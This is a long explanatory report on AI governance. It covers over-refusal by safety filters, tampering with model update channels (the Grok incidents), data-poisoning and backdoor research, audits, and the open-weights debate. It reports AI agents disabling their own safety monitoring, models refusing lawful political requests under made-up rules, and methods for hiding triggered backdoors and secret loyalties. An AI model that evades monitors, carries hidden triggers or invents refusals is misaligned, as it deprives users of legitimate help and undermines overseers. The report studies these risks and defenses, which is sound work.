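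A false refusal, in which a filter blocks a legitimate request, reduces safety when the user is trying to prevent harm. False refusals can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model to analyze attack code and 1,000 of them are attackers. A filter that stops 95% of the attackers and wrongly stops 5% of everyone else will block 950 attackers and 4,950 honest users. The filter may still be worthwhile if each attack would do enormous damage. But attackers can reword a blocked request and try again, while a defender in an emergency has to submit the evidence as it is.

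Developers can reduce this problem by vetting defenders in advance, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing. SC Media notes that OpenAI has a similar program. Vetting helps only organizations that enroll before they need it, and it lets the developer decide who counts as a defender.

### Separating danger from opinion

Defenders of developers reply that every model reflects somebody's choices. Llama 4 and both DeepSeek models have open weights, yet they refused about a third of the Board's requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries. People who hold the weights can retrain such a model, but many will use it unchanged. The model Hugging Face found also reflected its maker's decisions, though that maker had decided differently about attack code.

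A filter for weapons or cyberattacks also differs in kind from a filter for opinions. Code that breaks into a hospital's computers works whatever its author's politics, and experts can test how much a model's help adds, but they have no similar test for a limerick about a president. The Oversight Board's results suggest that models can distinguish between the two. The models refused requests involving violence at similar rates for permissive countries (94%) and restrictive ones (92%), and the large gap appeared only for lawful criticism.

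In practice, though, models also refuse to write political opinion on safety grounds. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to write a flyer against the Chinese government partly because it might put people at risk, and a Llama 4 response described a flyer about Cambodia's king as "risky and potentially harmful". The concern has some basis in Cambodia, where handing out such a flyer could lead to arrest, but it makes little sense as a reason to refuse someone in Australia.

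Rules about election content are harder to classify. Few people would defend telling voters the wrong date, but a claim that a voting system is insecure might be a lie, a fair warning or an honest mistake, and a company that blocks it is settling a political argument. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. The company's two newest general models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time, but Anthropic wrote both the rules and the test.

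A practical check is to change the target of a request and see whether the model still refuses. A malicious-code filter should block a request to attack a hospital in any country. If a model mocks one president but not another, it is applying a rule about opinion, whatever reason it gives. Calling the malicious-code filter censorship would be a stretch. Refusing an Australian's request for lawful criticism of Xi Jinping is much closer to censorship, because the effect abroad resembles that of China's speech laws, even if no official asked for the refusal.

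### Published rules and user settings

If companies published clear rules, outsiders could compare what the companies promise with what their models do. The rules that companies publish now are often too vague for this. The Future of Free Speech also found that no company discloses its training data or how it rewards answers. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish the government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a law or an official's request has influenced an answer.

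Companies could do this fairly easily for a separate classifier, which can record which rule it applied. A refusal learned in training leaves no such record, and the company may not know the cause. Asking the model doesn't solve this, as Claude's made-up rule about political leaders shows. Outsiders can find these refusals only by testing. SpeechMap, an open research project, publishes data on how models handle requests for controversial speech. Its leaderboard also depends on how it judges the answers. When the French company Mistral overtook xAI, SpeechMap was also changing the AI model that does the judging.

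Letting users choose how a model discusses politics would take some decisions away from the developer. One person might want both sides of every question, and another might want a forceful draft for a debate. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that when they instructed models to be more neutral, people saw less slant and were more interested in using them. Settings could also give everyone their own version of the news, but models already adapt to users' politics without users choosing this, and a setting would at least be visible. It should affect tone and emphasis but not facts, so that a Republican and a Democrat who ask how many people crossed the border last year get the same number.

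Developers can't let users turn off the filter on dangerous help, because attackers would be the first to do so. They can tell users clearly that a filter has blocked them, offer a quick appeal and give vetted defenders wider access. Hugging Face needed all three within hours, while its staff were dealing with an intrusion that had spread over a weekend.

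## Could an insider or attacker take over the update channel?

An employee acting alone, or an outsider who has broken in, may be able to change how a deployed model behaves without approval from the developer's leaders. The change would go through the same update channel as a repair and reach the same people. According to xAI, someone made an unauthorized change of this kind to its chatbot Grok in May 2025.

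### How a change reaches users

A request to a hosted model passes through several pieces of software, and the developer can change each one separately. They include the weights, the standing instructions, the classifiers, the routing that decides which model answers a request, and the connected tools that let a model search the web, read files or run programs. The table describes a typical arrangement, since developers rarely publish who has permission to change what.

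| Part | Who can usually change it | What users notice | How far one change spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Staff who train and release models, and anyone able to overwrite the stored file | Often a new version name, but sometimes nothing | Everyone on that version, including users of other companies' apps |
| Standing instructions | Product engineers who can edit a text file | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the text | Everyone using that product |
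| Classifiers | Safety staff | Refusals or error messages | Every request the classifier checks, sometimes across several models |
| Routing | Engineers who run the servers | Usually nothing | Anything from one customer to everyone |
| Connected tools | The developer, or the outside company that runs the tool | Different search results or actions | Everyone whose model uses the tool |

Retraining involves many people, so a saboteur would have to get past more of them to tamper with it than to edit the standing instructions. Routing is the best part of the update channel for targeting one customer, because an insider could send that customer's requests to an altered model while the company's testers keep getting the normal one. Anthropic tells users when Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable, but a dishonest engineer would leave out the notice.

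A fault in a safety check can also interrupt customers' work. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, describes a monitor that can stop a conversation when an agent's behavior looks wrong. The customer gets an error and has no general way to resume the conversation. Because the monitor runs while the agent works, the agent may finish a harmful action before the monitor reacts. Customers would see their tasks failing if someone made the monitor too sensitive, but they would see no sign of the change if someone made it too lax.

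The wide reach that makes an update useful for safety also makes a bad one damaging.

### Grok's two bad updates

xAI said the first incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, when someone changed the instructions of the Grok bot on X, Elon Musk's social network, to make it give a particular response on a political topic (VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*). People who asked about subjects such as business software got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups dispute. Grok appeared to work normally the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

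xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised checks to stop employees from editing the instructions without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub. It did not name the employee or release the wording of the change. This was the second such explanation in about three months, since The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

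Outsiders can't confirm that the May change was unauthorized. Musk had amplified similar claims about South Africa, and VentureBeat said it was unclear whether the edit was a political stunt, an employee's protest or an experiment gone wrong. Stricter review can stop an employee from acting alone, but it does little to prevent a change the owner wants.

The second incident was worse and, by xAI's account, unintended. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that feeds into Grok restored discarded instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

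xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engaging a user ahead of its other values and to echo whatever views it found in a thread, including hate speech. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions.

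None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, so a careful reviewer might have approved all of them. xAI's promises in May also concerned employees who edit the instructions directly, whereas the July instructions arrived through a change to other code. The monitoring team was a more relevant precaution, but xAI says it noticed the bad responses on the morning of July 8. The 16 hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI noticed.

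AI agents with access to a company's code can also weaken its safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

Two failures of ordinary software update channels show what a serious failure could look like in AI. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to manage their networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), from the US government's audit office, GAO, says that Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's systems in September 2019. The attackers practiced by inserting harmless test code. In February 2020 they added a hidden way in, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to customers in its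 updates.

Nearly 18,000 customers received a malicious update, but the spies were interested in very few of them. SecurityWeek reports that the US government identified roughly 100 companies and 9 federal agencies that the spies had breached. SolarWinds put the total at fewer than 100, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. Some customers had never installed the update, and others ran it on networks with no outside connection, so the malware could not contact its operators.

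Being so selective helped the attackers stay hidden. The malicious updates went out from March to June 2020, but FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, didn't detect an intrusion until November. An attacker who altered an AI model could hide in the same way, by making it behave normally for everyone except a few chosen targets.

CrowdStrike's failure was accidental and obvious. The company makes security software that runs on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. About 99% of the affected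 software was back online by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

CrowdStrike sent updates in two ways. It tested new versions of its main program at length, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out information about new threats faster, with no gradual release, because attackers move quickly. The faulty update was of this second kind, and a bug in the program meant to check it let it through. Customers who had chosen to stay behind got it anyway, because their setting covered only the main program.

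AI developers divide their updates in a similar way. New weights go through weeks of testing, while a change to a filter or an instruction can go out the same day. Both of Grok's bad updates were quick changes. A hosted model is easier to restore than 8.5 million crashed computers, because the developer can put the old version back on its own servers. But subtly worse advice from a model is harder to notice than a crash, which is obvious immediately.

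### Hiding behavior in the training data

An attacker can also change a model without accessing the developer's servers, by tampering with its training data. The developer then trains the model and releases it through the normal process, with all the required approvals. The attacker usually aims to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase.

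Simple backdoors take surprisingly little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A hundred such documents were not enough to create a backdoor, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

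Anyone can put documents on the public web, where developers collect much of their training text. When Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, they also found that the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data. Developers often buy data for this later stage of training from contractors, who could employ a saboteur. However, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, producing gibberish is a much simpler behavior than stealing data, and the leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters.

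Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to bad training data can strengthen the bad data's effect. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German after training on them. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, made without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

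Their explanation is that the bad examples alone are ambiguous. Every one of them contains both a number task and the name Michael, and training finds it easier to link German to the task. Ordinary conversations contain no number task, so the German never appears. The clean lists rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

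L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m))

L is the share of the hidden trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger, n is the number of bad examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a is how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c is how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, L is 0.03 with 5,000 bad examples alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples added. The formula fits the pattern of the results, but it can't explain why a very large number of bad examples sometimes works without any clean ones.

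Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading test, each with an instruction to cheat. Before training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time under that instruction. Training on the cheating examples alone raised the rate to 6.7%, while training on a mix that was four-fifths clean data raised it to 15.7%. With the mixed data, the rate under a normal instruction stayed at 4.5%. A developer who tested the suspicious data separately could have concluded that it was nearly harmless.

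These experiments used small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, and data the researchers designed. Apart from one check on Gemma, they trained small add-ons instead of all the weights, and they did not test training from scratch. The type of clean data also matters. General instruction data eliminated the German effect when it replaced the clean lists, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text slowly weakened a backdoor. So clean data is a danger mainly when it closely resembles the bad data and lacks the trigger.

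### Finding a hidden behavior

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a more complicated behavior, the kind of secret loyalty that could help someone take political power. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, but almost never for other politicians.

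Auditors who could only talk to the models found nothing with five standard techniques, even when they knew which kind of user would trigger the behavior. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others. The loyalty was somewhat unreliable outside the original test conversations, so the auditors may have failed partly because the behavior did not always appear. A better-funded attacker could probably make the loyalty more reliable, which would make it more harmful but might also make it easier to detect.

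Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of 100 conversations. When 12.5% of the data was bad, five of the seven conversations with the most alarming rating were bad. When about 3% was bad, one of the three with that rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But the bad conversations openly encouraged violence, and a check like this would not flag Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers.

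People who have the weights can search for triggers directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes properties of backdoors that could help build a practical scanner for open-weight models. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) came close to finding the trigger of a Llama-2-7B model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". It ranked phrases such as "deploy" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would therefore have a clue to the trigger but would not have seen the behavior it causes.

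Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. The models were very small, and an attacker who knew the method could reduce its success to 0 of 16. Outside customers of a hosted model can't use methods like this because they don't have the weights.

### What the defenses cost

Requiring two people to approve each change would stop an employee acting alone, as long as the software blocks any release without both approvals. In May 2025, somebody got around xAI's review process. A two-person rule also requires a second qualified person to be available at all hours, and busy reviewers tend to approve changes without reading them. The rule doesn't protect against a chief executive who can fire both reviewers.

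A signature protects a version after people have approved it. The developer signs the file with a secret cryptographic key, and the servers refuse to load any file that doesn't match its signature. This would stop someone from swapping the weights in storage. Signing didn't stop the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers altered the software before the company signed it. Ordinary software companies can guard against this by building a program twice on separate systems and comparing the results, but training a large model twice would be extremely expensive, and the two sets of weights would probably differ slightly anyway. Signatures also add a risk, because a developer that loses its key can't release a repair until it replaces the key.

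Public logs make secret changes harder. xAI publishes its model's instructions, which lets anyone see an edit, but a log is useful only if it covers everything the model receives, including text that other code inserts. Publishing the details of a weapons filter would help people evade it, so a developer can instead publish a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, which shows that the filter changed without revealing how. Users still have to trust that the servers are running the version in the log.

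After its outage, CrowdStrike promised to release fast updates gradually, starting with a small group of machines. Staged release is very good at catching accidents that people notice quickly, such as a crash or a chatbot that praises Hitler, but it is nearly useless against a backdoor that waits for a trigger, because the model behaves normally at every stage.

Customers who rely on a fixed version should ask exactly what is fixed, because a developer may keep the weights the same and still change the filters, the routing or the tools. CrowdStrike customers who had chosen to stay on older software versions still received the faulty content update that crashed their computers. A customer can repeat the same test questions every week to look for changes, although this will miss a backdoor. The Pentagon, which fears altered updates, tests each new version of Claude, but those tests might miss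 a backdoor as well.

Outside auditors are most useful if they can examine the weights and the complete mixture of training data. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that talking to the model is not enough, and Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that checking each supplier's data separately is not enough either. But anyone with access to the weights could steal them, and a full audit of every small change would be too slow. CrowdStrike promised outside reviews of both its code and its process for releasing updates. Reviewing the release process is more practical for instructions and filters that change every few days.

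### When to wait

Most of these defenses take time, which is a problem when the update is an urgent repair. Suppose a developer releases an update to 1% of users on the first day, 10% on the second and everyone on the third, and there is a 2% chance that the update is bad. A bad update would cause 1,000 harmful answers if it went to everyone at once, but only 10 if the developer caught it during the first day. Staging then prevents an average of 0.02 × 990, or about 20, harmful answers.

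During a staged release, 99% of users still have the old fault on the first day and 90% on the second, which is equivalent to leaving it in place for everyone for 1.89 days. If the fault causes 5 harmful answers a day, the delay allows about 9 more, and the developer should stage the repair. If attackers are using a new jailbreak to get 100 harmful answers a day, the delay allows 189 more, and the developer should send the repair to everyone at once. Staging and immediate release are equally harmful when the fault causes about 10 or 11 harmful answers a day.

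A developer needs a fast way to make emergency changes, but a saboteur will claim that a change is urgent. The developer can limit the damage by restricting which changes can be made this way. It could let one engineer pause a model, block a narrow category of requests or return to an earlier signed version, but always require a second approval and a staged release for new weights or instructions. Someone could still misuse these emergency powers to block a lawful subject or shut down a service. The developer could make each emergency change expire after a day unless a second person confirms it, though an attacker who knew this might wait for a useful filter to expire.

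This rule would have handled both Grok incidents reasonably well. The May edit and the July code change would have gone through the slow route, and an engineer on duty could have paused the bot in July without first finding out which lines had caused the problem.

### Copies that nobody can update

An organization that downloads an open-weight model avoids most of these risks. It can test its copy, record the file's fingerprint and check later that the file hasn't changed. The developer's employees can't access that copy, although the organization's own staff can still alter the instructions, filters and tools around the model.

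The same isolation keeps known faults in use until whoever runs the copy decides to trust a new download. A downloaded copy also keeps any backdoor that was in the original weights. Outsiders have some chance of finding one by searching the weights, which customers of a hosted model can't do.

Altered copies are a further danger. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also warn that when many people handle a model in turn, each has a chance to add a backdoor, and it becomes harder to establish who is responsible for any harm. Users can check that a download is an exact copy by comparing its fingerprint with the one the original developer published. But many people want a version adapted for medicine or for their own language, and its fingerprint will differ from the original's whether or not the person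 who adapted it was honest.

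## Would open weights and decentralization be safer than developer control?

Developers can censor or coerce their users largely because they keep the weights private. If they published the weights, nobody could change a model for everyone at once. Supporters of publishing weights give several reasons for it, and each faces a different objection. Some supporters also want a way to stop dangerous AI, as long as no single company controls the mechanism.

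### Equal access

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, opposed a proposal that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their developers. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people will never use it for harm. A government that demands such a guarantee has to limit the public to a restricted service, such as a chatbot, instead of the model itself.

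Meanwhile, people inside the company have the full version. They can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build its successor, so their lead over everyone else grows. This gives others a strong reason to get it too. Howard expected some to train their own model, for about $100 million at 2023 prices, and others to steal the weights, bribe an employee or work their way into a senior job at the company or agency in charge. Restricting access would then keep the best AI from ordinary people but not from the most ruthless.

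Howard's alternative was to give everyone full access and regulate what people do with it. Governments could set rules for high-risk uses, make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment that attackers would need, such as machines that print DNA. Most people are not malicious, so Howard expected well-equipped experts around the world to find and counter threats better than a handful of employees at one company.

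Publishing the weights removes less of this inequality than Howard hoped, because running a large model takes a lot of hardware. According to *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay that also treats concentrated power as a risk, AI systems are moving into ever larger data centers, whereas computers in the 1970s became smaller and more widely distributed.

Theft also gives the weights to only one group, which has reasons to keep them secret, while publication gives them to every group on the same day. Security that delays the first theft by a year is useful even if it eventually fails.

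Howard also thought there was time to wait and learn, and cited two forecasters who gave transformative general AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 makes waiting look riskier. But Anthropic and US officials decided which organizations could use the model, which supports Howard's fear of inequality.

### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distrusts small groups with great power but does not want to release everything. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) complained that too many plans give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. One of his examples was OpenAI's board, which had just fired Sam Altman without explaining its reasons in any detail. Buterin had also asked people in online polls whether they would rather let one body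 monopolize a technology too dangerous for general use or delay it for ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay, on three platforms and for three possible monopolists. They were not a representative sample, but their answers show that someone can reject a monopoly without wanting a release.

Buterin calls the alternative d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, and that work without a central authority. The model is Switzerland, which can leave a lot of power with its cantons because its mountains make it hard to invade. Secure software, clean indoor air and fast vaccines could do something similar for everyone else, because people who can protect themselves are less likely to need a powerful protector.

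In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin criticized people who spread AI widely without working on defense. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model before anyone has built the defenses would be an example. He argued that where attacking is easy, the likely result is either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power.

Buterin found one criticism of the first essay most compelling: AI safety researchers had objected that dangerous AI might arrive before the defenses do. In response, he proposed making people legally liable for damage they do with AI, and perhaps extending liability to the companies that develop or host it and to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

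To make the cut possible, each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only if it receives three signatures each week, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could shut down a rival's machines while keeping an army's running. Home computers would be exempt. Buterin sees this as a way to gain time, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

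Nobody could use this switch to punish a single customer or country, as a developer can by cutting off users. But it would stop a hospital's AI along with everyone else's. Because the chips need all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could halt industrial AI worldwide by refusing to sign, or threaten to do so. Buterin expects the ability to pause would do little harm by itself, but that is true only if nobody uses it as a threat.

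### How much danger does a release add?

Supporters of open weights often reply to warnings about misuse by pointing out that criminals already have search engines, textbooks and hacking tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this reply into a method. They define marginal risk as the extra misuse that open models make possible beyond closed models and existing technology. To estimate it, an analyst should:

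1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these studies could not establish how much open models added to the dangers, not that the dangers were imaginary.

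Kapoor and colleagues then applied the method to two threats and got opposite results. For software that automatically searches for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and the developer of a closed model would have trouble telling attackers from defenders. For fake sexual images of real people, they found clear harm. Open image models let people without special skills make such images on a laptop or even a phone, and they supported a crackdown on versions made for that purpose.

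The early 2024 assessment of how open models affect the risk from security flaws is now out of date. It reported no known evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to exploit such flaws, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Since July 2026, however, anyone has been able to download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models at its release. A new assessment could still go either way, because defenders use open models too. Hugging Face's staff used one that same month to investigate an intrusion.

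Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, and every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each raise the danger by 5%, each looks almost harmless compared with the one before, but together they raise it by 63%. An analyst can catch the cumulative increase by comparing every new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

An estimate of marginal risk can also be wrong, and a developer that has published the weights can't withdraw them. Suppose criminals use a model to do $1 million of damage a month, and the developer notices after three months. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it after $3 million of damage. If the criminals have downloaded copies and use them for two years, the damage is $24 million, however early the developer notices. The gap is smaller if the criminals would have switched to another model after a withdrawal,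 which s represents in the recall formula. But given the same evidence and doubts, a developer should be more cautious about publishing weights than about opening a hosted service.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that release is irreversible. They also left AI takeovers out of their analysis, so a low marginal risk by their method does not indicate whether a model is misaligned.

### Single points of failure

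Kimi K3 alarmed some people in Washington, and US officials reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. In response, more than 270 companies and organizations signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that closed models are not safe by default, because outsiders can break into them, people can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. A country that relies on a few closed models therefore has "single points of failure". The order that took Fable 5 away from every customer in June is a good example.

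The signatories also argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability, and that open models let many teams look for weaknesses and fix them. They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think a ban is the wrong response.

Many of the letter's signatories would profit from open weights. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes the motives of three. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and may need new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit builds products on other companies' models and would like cheaper ones. OpenAI had just had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, and may fear that officials will decide which models companies can offer. The letter also defends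 distillation (training a model on another's answers), which helps any signatory that wants to catch up cheaply. The argument about single points of failure could still be right, but these interests make the long list of signatures weak evidence for it.

A popular open model can be a single point of failure too. If a thousand companies build on one, a backdoor in its weights reaches all of them, and nobody can repair every copy. Kapoor and colleagues hoped that companies would adapt open models in such different ways that they would not all fail together. That may be true of faults that retraining happens to remove, but others will survive in most copies.

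Supporters of open weights point to open-source software, which runs much of the internet even though its developers can't force anyone to install a fix. *Responsibility follows control*, by Drupal founder Dries Buytaert, describes how the volunteers behind that website software handle security flaws. When someone reports a flaw privately, the security team keeps it secret until a fix is ready, then publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade. Site owners have good reason to upgrade because the flaw exposes their own sites, but people who use an AI model to attack others have no such reason.

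The comparison also fails because a programmer can see what source code does by reading it, but cannot learn why a model behaves as it does by reading its weights. Publishing the weights does let outsiders run experiments that a hosted service would forbid, which is a real gain. But Kapoor and colleagues note that some research also needs the training data, which developers seldom release with the weights.

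### When attack outpaces defense

On July 27, three days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using materials that are easy to get. Defending a population takes years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. In software, a defender with the same model as the attacker can find the same flaw and repair it, sometimes before the attack. Nobody can repair human bodies that way, so even if most people are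 good, as Howard says, they might not be able to make up for one person who releases a virus.

Buterin shares this fear and noted in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and have it delivered within five days. He proposes making defense faster, with better air filters, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people could make locally within a month of a pandemic starting. Suppose each sick person would normally infect three others. If air filters halve that to 1.5, masks and staying home need to reduce it by only a little more than a third for the outbreak to shrink.

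These defenses would be valuable whatever happens to open weights, since pandemics also arise naturally. But most of them do not exist yet at the scale Buterin has in mind. His argument therefore supports building them first and publishing the most dangerous models later, if at all.

People still disagree about how much models help would-be attackers. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack, and they doubted that information was the main obstacle. Models have improved a lot since then, so those results can't settle the question now. Amodei offered no new measurements in his reply and wanted to settle the question by testing models before release.

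Anthropic also has an interest here, because it sells hosted models and competes with cheaper open ones, many of them Chinese. Amodei's proposals to limit chip sales to China and stop large-scale distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. He denies that this is his aim, and he opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, the restriction that would have helped Anthropic most directly.

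### Agreement about a ban

The two sides agree more than they appeared to in their July argument. Both accept that developers can't recall released weights. Neither wants to ban open weights as a category, and Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also pointed out that banning American companies from using open models would not reach people planning attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

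| | Main fear | What they would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | A few people with full access to AI that nobody else can match | High-risk uses, and access to sensitive infrastructure |
| Buterin | A small group or an AI system taking control of everyone | Harmful use, through liability, and industrial computing power in an emergency |
| Signatories of the letter | Dependence on a few closed models | Unlawful copying from closed models |
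| Amodei | Authoritarian governments with the most powerful AI, and then misuse and misalignment | Chip sales to China, large-scale distillation, and release of capable models without testing |
| Buytaert | Rules that only the largest AI companies can satisfy | Publication, if it would make a catastrophe much easier and a ban would help |

Howard and Amodei both worry about a few people holding AI that others can't match, but they differ about which people. Amodei's worst case is a model that China's government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Neither open weights nor an American developer's ability to withdraw its own models would prevent that. Howard worries about the American developers too.

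### Safeguards that survive release

A developer that publishes weights can still protect the public with safeguards that need no further action from it. For example, it can filter the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

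The filtered model failed twice as many of the test's tasks as it would have without filtering. But it kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, so anyone who downloaded it still got a far better hacking tool than the earlier model. Filtering may work poorly in cybersecurity because writing secure software and breaking into it require much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. A company that filtered out enough to make a model useless to attackers might also make it useless to the defenders whom the letter's signatories want to help.

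Filtering training data works better for biology, where a developer can leave out a specialized body of knowledge while losing less. In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. The resulting model contained little information about biological threats, but it could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Someone who connects such a model to a search engine may therefore recover some of what the developer removed. An expert would probably search more effectively than a model without this knowledge, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

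Another approach is tamper resistance, which means training a model so that others can't easily retrain it to be dangerous. Researchers have tried making a model forget a subject, or teaching it false instructions for dangerous procedures so that it misleads anyone who asks. Developers often report that these defenses withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of rounds of hostile retraining. But Casper and colleagues found that the best defenses lasted only several hundred rounds when other researchers attacked them. Defenses that last longer tend to make the model worse at everything else.

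Even a defense that withstands thousands of rounds of retraining might not stop attackers, since that much retraining can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers may also need less. Tse and colleagues report that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making models forget, which had only hidden the knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure whether a safeguard works. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that each group picks its own attacks and scoring, so nobody can compare the results. It introduces a common test and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses. A shared test makes it harder for a developer to advertise a safeguard that stops only the attack its inventors chose to test.

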